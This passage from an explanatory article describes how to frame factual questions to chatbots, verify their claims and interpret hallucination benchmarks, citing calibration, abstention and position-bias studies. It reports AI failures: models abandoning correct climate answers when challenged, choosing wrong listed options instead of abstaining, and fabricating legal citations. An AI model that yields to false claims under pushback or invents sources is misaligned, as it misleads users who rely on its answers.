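With options, GPT-4o's calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.450 to 0.037. Most of the gap closed because accuracy rose. Confidence was already high and can't have fallen by much. Without options, an error of 0.450 at 35% accuracy means that average confidence was at most about 80%. With options, it must have been between 70% and 77%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy didn't rise enough to close the gap, and its calibration error with options was still 0.320.

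Abstentions fell from 7.9% of the questions (about 340) to just one, because the prompt told the model to answer only from the list and guaranteed that the right answer was there.

### Options that give the answer away

Clues in the options themselves may also account for some of the 22 points. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) hid the questions of a Ukrainian examination for judges and showed models only the four options. A filter had already removed the items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer without seeing the question, which left 8,128. GPT-5.6 still chose the right option 51.5% of the time, about twice the rate of chance.

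One item is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one replaces "minor" with "various", which isn't how the law is written. A model that has learned the Civil Code's wording can pick out the real provision without seeing the question, even if the options are shuffled.

Most of the 18 models Ovcharov tested gained little from the options alone, so the effect depends on the model as well as the list. Options that are only years or dates can contain fewer clues. When the options are sentences, someone checking a suspicion should make them equally detailed, because a detailed favorite among vague alternatives signals which one to choose.

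### When the right answer isn't on the list

A user who doesn't know someone's birthday can't be sure that the options they give the model include the right date. If the right date is missing, the useful reply is "none of these", and models are much worse at giving that reply than at choosing the right answer when it is listed.

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced the right option in exam questions with "None of the above", making that the right answer. Scores fell by 30% to 50% across 28 models. DeepSeek-V3's score dropped from 90.8% to 65.7%. When "None of the above" replaced a wrong option instead, scores stayed close to normal. Adding the option to a list therefore has little effect on accuracy when the right answer is listed, but models choose it in only some of the cases where the right answer is missing.

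These models are from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do better but are still unreliable. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the right option from 1,118 mathematics questions and let the models reply "ABSTAIN". GPT-5 still picked a wrong option 11.6% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 20.7% of the time. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tested eleven models on questions with the right option removed and let them answer "none". They gave a false answer between 12% and 97.5% of the time.

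The replies that Kim and Jung reproduce show how this happens. GPT-5-mini correctly calculated that a series summed to about 1.582, then chose the closest option, 1.618. On another question, it found that the answer was 3, which wasn't listed. Its reply then cited a better-known problem whose answer is 6, treated that as the intended question, and chose 6. In exams, one of the options is almost always right, so a model trained on them could learn to look for the nearest match. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposed that models choose the best of the available options, even if it isn't correct.

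The wording of the way out makes a large difference. The table shows the share of questions on which each model picked a wrong option after the right one was removed. It covers questions that the model had answered correctly three times out of three when the right option was present.

| Model | Told only the scoring | "If you are unsure" | "If none of the given choices is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
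| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |

The wording "If you are unsure" had little effect, probably because the models weren't unsure. GPT-5-mini had the right sum for the series but needed a prompt that allowed it to reject the listed answers. Raising the penalty for a wrong choice from half a point to two points also had little effect, with GPT-5-mini's rate staying between 12.8% and 13.2%. The option's wording matters too. Tam and colleagues found that when the option read "None of the above", GPT-4o-mini recognised a missing answer 47.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% when it read "Answer not found".

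The mathematics results probably understate the risk for factual questions. A model can calculate a sum and then check whether it is among the options, but it can't calculate a birthday. On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option 46.5% of the time, compared with 14.4% in mathematics. Kim and Jung warn that the two sets also differ in other ways, including the number of options. If the higher rate applied to birthdays, and 30 lists out of 100 omitted the true date, the model would give a false date for about 14 of the 30.

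### Sixty percent for each of two birth years

Naming an answer can raise a model's confidence in it, even when the user expresses no opinion. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this suggestibility. A model with no information about a person called Kang Ji-hwan might give a 60% probability that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, a 60% probability that he was born in 1990. He can't have been born in both years, so the two probabilities should add up to no more than 100%.

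Each rating makes some sense by itself, because mentioning a year is weak evidence that it is correct, just as asking about a film scene is weak evidence that the scene exists. A model that knows the true year has stronger evidence than the suggestion.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin checked this with Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 1,000 trivia questions. They had it rate ten candidate answers to each question separately and added up the ratings. The totals tended to be higher on the questions it got wrong. A high total is therefore a sign that the model may be wrong, whichever answer it rates highest.

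Their correction divides the confidence in an answer by the total for all its rivals and itself:

corrected confidence = confidence in the answer / total confidence across the candidates

If two years each get 60%, the total is 120%, and dividing by that total lowers each to 50%. If a third year also gets 60%, the total is 180% and each drops to 33%. The method assumes that suggesting the years inflates all their percentages by about the same factor, so that dividing by the total removes the inflation.

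If the total is below 100%, the confidence stays as it is. If 1980 gets 30% and 1990 gets 10%, for example, dividing by the total of 40% would raise the 30% to 75%, though the low ratings more likely mean that the true year isn't among the candidates. The correction also requires that no two candidates can both be true. "1950" and "9 October 1950" can both be true, so counting both in full would wrongly lower the confidence in each. Wang and Stengel-Eskin used a second, small model to find such overlaps and reduce their weight. Without that step, the calibration error of the corrected confidence rose from 0.171 to 0.358.

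The full method averages this corrected confidence with the agreement among repeated answers. The two measures contain different information. When Qwen3-8B generated ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 questions, the candidate it was most likely to write was also the one it rated highest on only 592 of them. With five repeated answers and five rated rivals, the method gave better-calibrated confidence than 100 repeated answers. These ten calls needed about a third more computing than ten repeated answers, because each rival also requires a rating.

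The advantage is less clear in an ordinary chat window. On SimpleQA, Wang and Stengel-Eskin tried a version for GPT-4.1 that used only the model's written answers and percentages. It had a lower calibration error than repeated sampling (0.161 against 0.220), but it was worse at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones (a ranking score of 0.605 against 0.750). Asking the model to rate rival answers may therefore give a user a more realistic percentage, but someone deciding which of 20 birthdays to look up first would have done better to ask each question several times and count how often the answers agreed.

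### The order of the options

A model's choice can depend on where an option appears. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on a set of exam questions with every right answer placed first, then second, third and fourth, and compared the scores. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the scores for the best and worst positions, with the models' extended reasoning mode turned off.

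| Model | Direct answer | After "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The gaps were often larger in other languages. GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, even with the step-by-step instruction. Extended reasoning nearly removed the bias in a DeepSeek model, so the bias is less of a concern for people using a reasoning model in English. *Medmarks* (2026) still found that the order of the options could cause leading models to make mistakes on medical questions.

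An average can also hide changes in individual answers. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the answer options in a US law school admission test. The leading models changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of their answers, and two small ones changed 25% to 30%. No model's accuracy changed significantly, because the models gained roughly as many correct answers as they lost.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, separate how often answers change from which positions they favor. They ask each question once for every rotation of its options, so that with four options each one appears once in each place. A model that always picks 1950 then spreads its choices evenly over the four positions. One that always picks the first position ends up choosing four different years. Under these conditions, a common measure of bias is exactly a product:

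unevenness across positions = share of questions whose answer changes × how strongly those answers favor certain positions

A model that changes 40% of its answers with a skew of 0.05 gets the same score (0.02) as one that changes 5% with a skew of 0.40, but the first is much less dependable for someone asking a single question.

Across 41 open-weight models, reordering the options mostly changed answers where the top two options had similar probabilities. Reordering a list is therefore an easy way to detect when no option is clearly the most probable. An answer that stays the same in every order can still be wrong, just as a model can repeat the same mistake when asked a question several times. Combining the results from one order and its reverse removed about a third of the changes, but in some of those cases the combined answer was wrong.

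Options the model has effectively ruled out can also affect its answer. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), Qwen3-8B changed 15.3% of its answers to 20-option questions when only those options changed position. It is better to remove implausible options before asking for a final comparison.

### From a list of candidates to a set of weights

These results suggest a procedure for questions with a few plausible answers.

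1. Ask for candidates before asking for a judgment: "List up to five years in which X might have been born. Don't say which is most likely." Once a model has committed itself to 1949, the other years are likely to be token alternatives.
2. Add any candidates from documents or other people, and remove duplicates and overlaps. The model's own list isn't enough for obscure facts, since the five guesses in Zhang and colleagues' SimpleQA test usually omitted the right answer.
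3. Open a new chat, shuffle the candidates and add "none of these". Ask for weights that sum to 100%, and allow the model to reply "cannot tell" instead of giving weights.
4. Repeat in another new chat with the order reversed, and compare the weights.

A prompt for the third step could read: "In which year was X born: 1951, 1949, 1950, or none of these? The right year may not be on the list. Give each of the four options a weight, so that the weights sum to 100. If you have no basis for weights, reply 'cannot tell'."

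"None of these" and "cannot tell" have different uses. A biography that puts X's birth in the 1930s would justify a high weight on "none of these". The retirement notice gives X's age as 65 on 30 June 2016, which makes 1950 and 1951 about equally likely, so the best reply to the prompt is about 50% each. "Cannot tell" is for a model with no information about X at all. Including it among the weighted options would make the result unclear, since 30% on "cannot tell" could belong to any of the years.

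Suppose the user has no document, and the two runs give these invented weights.

| Option | First order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 35% | 20% | 27.5% |
| 1950 | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| 1951 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| None of these | 20% | 25% | 22.5% |

The model's top choice changes from 1949 to 1950, which shows that it has no firm preference. On average, 1950 ranks first, but there is still a 65% chance that the year is something else. That estimate can help someone decide which volume of a birth register to open first, but it is far too uncertain for the engraver to use.

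Weights that sum to 100% can look more trustworthy than they are. Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out that a model rating all the candidates in one prompt can use simple arithmetic to make them add up, which hides the warning sign of a total like 180%. Compared with asking about one answer, asking for several guesses with confidences in a single prompt lowered GPT-4.1's calibration error from 0.547 to 0.338 in their tests but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.409 to 0.535.

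When the percentage matters, the user can have the model rate each candidate in a separate chat, then divide each rating by the total. If 1950 gets 70%, 1949 gets 50% and 1951 gets 40%, the total is 160%, and 1950 falls to 44%. This takes three chats instead of one, but the single prompt is good enough when the user only wants a shortlist.

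## Checking an answer and testing whether a framing helps

Even with a good framing, the date a model gives is usually only probably right, and the user has to look it up to be sure. Someone who asks many similar questions can also test the framing to learn how often its answers will be wrong.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Suppose a chatbot replies: "X was born on 9 October 1950 and joined the company in 1979. When he retired in June 2016, the company magazine called him 'the finest bridge designer of his generation' (Spring 2016, p. 12)." This reply makes at least five claims, and any of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

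| Claim | Where to check it |
|---|---|
| Born on 9 October 1950 | Birth register, or the newsletter about his 70th birthday |
| Joined in 1979 | Company archive |
| Retired in June 2016 | The retirement notice |
| The magazine's Spring 2016 issue has an article about him | Library catalogue, then the issue |
| The article contains those words | Page 12 |

If a reply makes five claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The reply therefore has about a 23% chance of containing at least one error, even though each claim is probably true.

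Names, dates, figures, quotations and references are worth checking first, because models are most likely to invent these arbitrary details and a source can confirm or refute each one. The source has to be outside the model, so neither a second reply from the chatbot nor an unopened link counts.

References take the most work to check, because the user has to confirm that the source exists, that its details are correct, and that it supports the claim. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a court rule with a similar standard, which requires verification that the legal authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". The legal researcher Charlotin, who keeps a database of court cases involving hallucinated material, records fabricated and misrepresented case law separately, and his entry for the British immigration case *Munir* lists one fabricated authority and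 four misrepresented ones. Checking only that each authority existed would have caught one of the five problems.

Failing to find a source is stronger evidence against some claims than others. A person's true birthday may appear nowhere online, so an unsuccessful search only leaves the date unverified. But a published judgment or journal article should be in a catalogue, and if it isn't, the model has probably made it up.

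### What a model can find by reviewing itself

Asking the model to check its own answer is much quicker, and it catches some errors. According to the reply about X, the magazine praised him when he retired in June, but the reply cites the spring issue, which would normally have come out earlier. Both details are in the context, so the model can detect the conflict on a second pass. It can also redo a sum or compare its reply with a document the user has pasted in. But a review, like reasoning before a reply, can't supply a missing fact such as the year X joined the company.

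Suppose a hypothetical set of replies contains 100 claims, 20 of them wrong, and a review flags 12 of the wrong claims and 8 of the right ones. Of the 80 unflagged claims, 8 are wrong, an error rate of 10% compared with 20% for the full set. The review helps a user decide which claims to look up first, but it doesn't replace looking them up.

The errors that remain after checking are likely to be the ones the model makes consistently. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found that techniques for detecting hallucinations measure consistency rather than correctness.

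"Are you sure?" is a particularly bad way to ask for a review, because a challenge can make a model drop a correct answer. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) describes research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 models tested dropped accurate answers about the climate when challenged.

A better request, made in a new chat, is "List every factual claim in this text and say what kind of record would confirm it." The model is good at splitting a text into claims, and the user can then check each claim against the records instead of relying on the model's judgment. The user should still compare the list with the original text in case the model omitted a claim.

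Self-correction also affects how much readers trust a chatbot. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) studied a chatbot called Drew that gave out misinformation. Drew seemed more credible when it corrected itself than when a webpage or an expert supplied the correction. One participant said that knowing Drew could correct misinformation made them trust its statements more. That trust is reasonable if the corrections are usually right. But when a chatbot changes its answer after a user pushes back, the "correction" may be the mistake, and it is written in the same candid tone.

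Asking a different model is somewhat better. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that people who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, though this may be because careful people are more likely both to check other sources and to answer accurately. Disagreement between two models is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because both may have learned the same error from the same pages.

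### Why reading carefully isn't enough

Judging whether an answer sounds right, as many people do, is a poor way to check it. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of right and wrong chatbot answers about gardening, medicine and mathematics. They gave the right answers an average rating of 3.77 and the wrong ones 3.62.

That gap is about a sixth of a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen right answer would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Participants also thought the wrong answers gave them almost as much information for judging accuracy as the right ones did, with average ratings of 3.38 and 3.45.

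People usually need some knowledge to write fluent, specific detail, so readers have learned to treat it as a sign of accuracy. But a language model writes an invented date as fluently as a real one.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes experiments by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which users trusted chatbots more when they were more conversational, even when their information was "ridiculously wrong". Yazan and colleagues also found that a warmer chatbot made people more likely to agree with its incorrect answers. In Liao and Sundar's experiments, a verification tool made users more skeptical. But such a tool helps only people who open it, and Yazan and colleagues found that some users always fact-check and others never do.

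People adjust their trust in a model when they find out which of its answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models were very effective at persuading people about scientific reasoning questions, including when they argued for false answers. When participants got feedback from outside the conversation, a model's record affected how far it could persuade them, though they still adjusted their trust far from perfectly. People can get this kind of feedback by looking up a few answers each week.

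### Invented citations in court

When professionals don't check a model's answers, the errors can end up in court filings. Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a party relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations. The software developer Willison (2025) counted 116 cases in it in late May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 by the end of that year. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gave a total of 1,545 on 4 June 2026. The company blog Vaquill reported 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States.

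These figures imply fewer than three new cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day since then. They don't show what share of filings contain invented citations, because nobody knows how many lawyers use AI to draft filings or how many fakes go unnoticed. Better detection could explain some of the increase.

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, mentions two American attorneys who had to pay more than $110,000 for briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. Searching a legal database for the 15 case names would probably have taken less than an hour.

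A legal database's own search box will show whether a case exists, but the database's AI assistant needs the same checking as any other chatbot. Magesh and colleagues (2025), cited by UNC Law Library, found that AI legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% even though they retrieve documents before answering.

### Setting up a test of a framing

Looking up every claim is slow, so users will want to rely on a prompt that seems to work, but even a sensible-sounding framing can make answers worse. The Open Data Institute tested models on questions about British public services and found that giving them examples to follow, which is common prompting advice, made their answers shorter and less accurate.

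A fair comparison of two framings takes some preparation.

1. Collect questions with answers that a reliable source confirms, and make them as similar as possible to the real ones. For X, these would be the birthdays of other retired engineers.
2. Add some questions that have no answer, such as the birthday of an engineer who doesn't exist. Any date is then wrong, and the model should abstain or point out the problem.
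3. Write the grading rules before reading any replies.
4. Put every question to the same model under both framings, with a new chat each time. Alternate between the framings, so that a software update halfway through affects both.
5. Repeat the whole test several times, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

The third step prevents a lot of arguing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses four grades in its test of factual knowledge, and illustrates them with a question about the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain without checking counts as not attempted. For birthdays, the user has to decide whether "1950" is correct, partially correct or an abstention. It also helps if the grader can't see which framing produced each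 reply, because people tend to grade replies to their own prompts more generously.

Separate counts matter because a single score can hide a change in how often the model guesses, as it did for GPT-5-mini. (If the framing also asks for a probability, the Brier score can go in a further column.)

### A comparison on 200 questions

In this invented example, the user compares a plain question with one that adds "A wrong date does three times as much harm as a right one does good, so reply 'I don't know' unless you are more than 75% sure." The test has 160 questions with known answers and 40 with no answer.

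| | Plain question | With the stated penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right | 96 | 88 |
| Answerable: wrong | 48 | 34 |
| Answerable: abstained | 16 | 38 |
| Unanswerable: wrong | 26 | 12 |
| Unanswerable: abstained | 14 | 28 |
| All wrong answers | 74 (37%) | 46 (23%) |

The penalty has cut wrong answers by 14 percentage points. Some of that could be luck, since a different 200 questions would have given somewhat different numbers. The margin of error depends on the questions for which the two framings gave different results. Suppose 34 questions got a wrong answer under both framings, 40 only under the plain one (call this b) and 12 only under the penalty (c). With n questions, the 95% margin is approximately

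1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The margin of error here is 1.96 × √(52 − 3.92)/200, or 6.8 percentage points, so the true improvement is probably between about 7 and 21 points. If the user had given each framing its own set of 200 questions, the margin would have been 8.9 points, because one set might have been harder. With only 50 questions and the same proportion of each result, it would have been nearly 14 points, about as large as the improvement.

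The penalty framing also produced 8 fewer right answers, a drop of 4 percentage points. If 18 questions got a right answer only under the plain framing and 10 only under the penalty, the margin of error is 5.2 points, so the drop may be due to chance. At face value, the penalty avoids 28 wrong answers but loses 8 right ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 8/28, or 0.29, times as much harm as a right answer does good.

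But at the stated penalty of 3, the new framing scores 88 − 3 × 46 = −50. That is clearly better than the plain question's −126, though still worse than not asking at all unless the user checks the answers.

The overall percentages depend on the share of questions that have no answer, which was a fifth in this test. If only 5% of the user's real questions are unanswerable, the wrong answers would come to about 32% and 22%, and the improvement would shrink to 10 points. The results should therefore list answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

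Running the test five times produces 1,000 replies per framing, but they still come from only 200 questions. Treating them as 1,000 separate questions would make the margin of error look much too small. Averaging the results for each question first avoids this, so that a question answered wrongly in three of five runs counts as 0.6. Repeating the test reduces the noise from sampling, but finding out whether the result holds for other engineers requires more questions.

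Trying many framings makes a false success more likely. A useless framing has about a 2.5% chance of beating the plain question by more than the margin of error. After 20 such attempts, the chance that at least one looks like a success is roughly 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰, if the attempts are independent). The best-scoring framing therefore needs another test on questions that weren't used to choose it.

### Answers that change with the wording and the day

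Two framings with the same score can produce correct answers to different questions. If each produces 70 correct answers to the same 100 questions, they might have all 70 in common or as few as 40. In the second case, the choice of framing determines whether the answer is correct for 60 of the questions.

Ganesh and colleagues use a measure they call prompt multiplicity to quantify how consistent a model's answers are. They found more than 50% inconsistency on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a test of medical hallucinations. They argue that looking only at correctness confuses different kinds of harm. For example, a model that gives everyone the same false dosage spreads one piece of misinformation, while a model that gives a different dosage each time is guessing, which a user can discover by asking again.

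They also found that supplying retrieved documents helps but can introduce further inconsistency. One likely reason is that a small change in the question leads the search to a different page.

Testing a framing means wording it in several ways. If "reply 'I don't know' unless you are more than 75% sure" scores 14 points higher than the plain question, but a paraphrase scores only 2 points higher, most of the gain depends on the exact wording, and the user can't yet conclude that the framing itself helps.

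Jackson and colleagues repeated their 6,000-question test ten times with a sample of models. The overall scores barely changed (the standard deviation was below 0.005), so they publish results from a single run. That is fine for comparing models, but individual answers can change even when the total stays steady, as with the shuffled law school test.

Answers also vary from day to day. Full Fact's October 2026 report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, assessed chatbots on factuality, transparency, timeliness, civic responsibility and consistency, meaning whether a chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and when the wording changes. The charity found clear failures of consistency in a handful of cases, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Such failures are a problem for anyone who checks a chatbot once and then relies on it.

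A handful of failures is a better reason to rerun a small part of a test every few weeks, and certainly after a new model appears, than to distrust everything a chatbot repeats.

### What a hallucination rate is a percentage of

Most users won't run a 200-question test and will look for a published hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. A common source of these rates is AA-Omniscience, the test by Jackson and colleagues from the company Artificial Analysis. Models take it without documents or search tools, and with instructions to answer only if they are confident.

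In April 2026, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, a record at the time, and had a hallucination rate of 86%. The two figures add up to far more than 100% because they have different denominators. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* defines the rate as

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially right + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every right answer. GPT-5.5 failed to give a right answer to 43% of the questions, and 86% of 43% is 37%, so about 37% of all its replies were wrong. This matches its net score of 20, which is the percentage right (57) minus the percentage wrong (37).

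Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* makes the mistake when it divides 86 by 57 and concludes that the model produced 1.51 false answers for every correct one. The right calculation is 37 divided by 57, or 0.65. The article also gives two competitors an accuracy of about 57%, which seems to be their score on a different index. Readers can calculate the competitors' accuracy from the article's hallucination rates and Artificial Analysis's published net scores.

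| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 57% | 37% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 50% | 55% | 22% | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 46% | 20% | 0.43 |

GPT-5.5 still does worst, so the article's main point holds, but the gap is much smaller. Gemini and Claude do about equally well, although their hallucination rates differ by 14 points.

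The same confusion makes good results look worse than they are. Voss reports that Google's then-unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon "hallucinates" 4.2% of the time. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version of Artificial Analysis' test in use in December 2026, lists Carbon at 4%, the lowest rate of any model, and still defines the rate the same way. Carbon therefore gave wrong answers to about 4% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Voss adds that it answered at least 45% of all questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of them.

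Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting got 79% of the questions right and has the highest net score, 67, which implies that about 12% of its replies were wrong.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of all questions | 79% | at least 45% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 12% | at most 2.3% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | about 57% | 4.2% |
| Wrong, of right and wrong answers together | 13% | at most 5% |

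Whether Fable or Carbon is better depends on the penalty for an error. With the net score's penalty of 1 point, Fable is ahead. With the engraver's penalty of 9, Fable would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 per 100 questions, while Carbon would score at least 24. Even if Carbon got only 45% right, it would overtake Fable at a penalty of about 3.5.

(Comparing the April and December figures directly would be another mistake. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the progress from GPT-5.5's 37% wrong to Fable's 12% is probably greater than it looks.)

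A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had the third-lowest rate in December, 8%, presumably because it declined most of the questions. A model that declined every question would have ranked fourth by net score among the 36 models in the original 2025 results.
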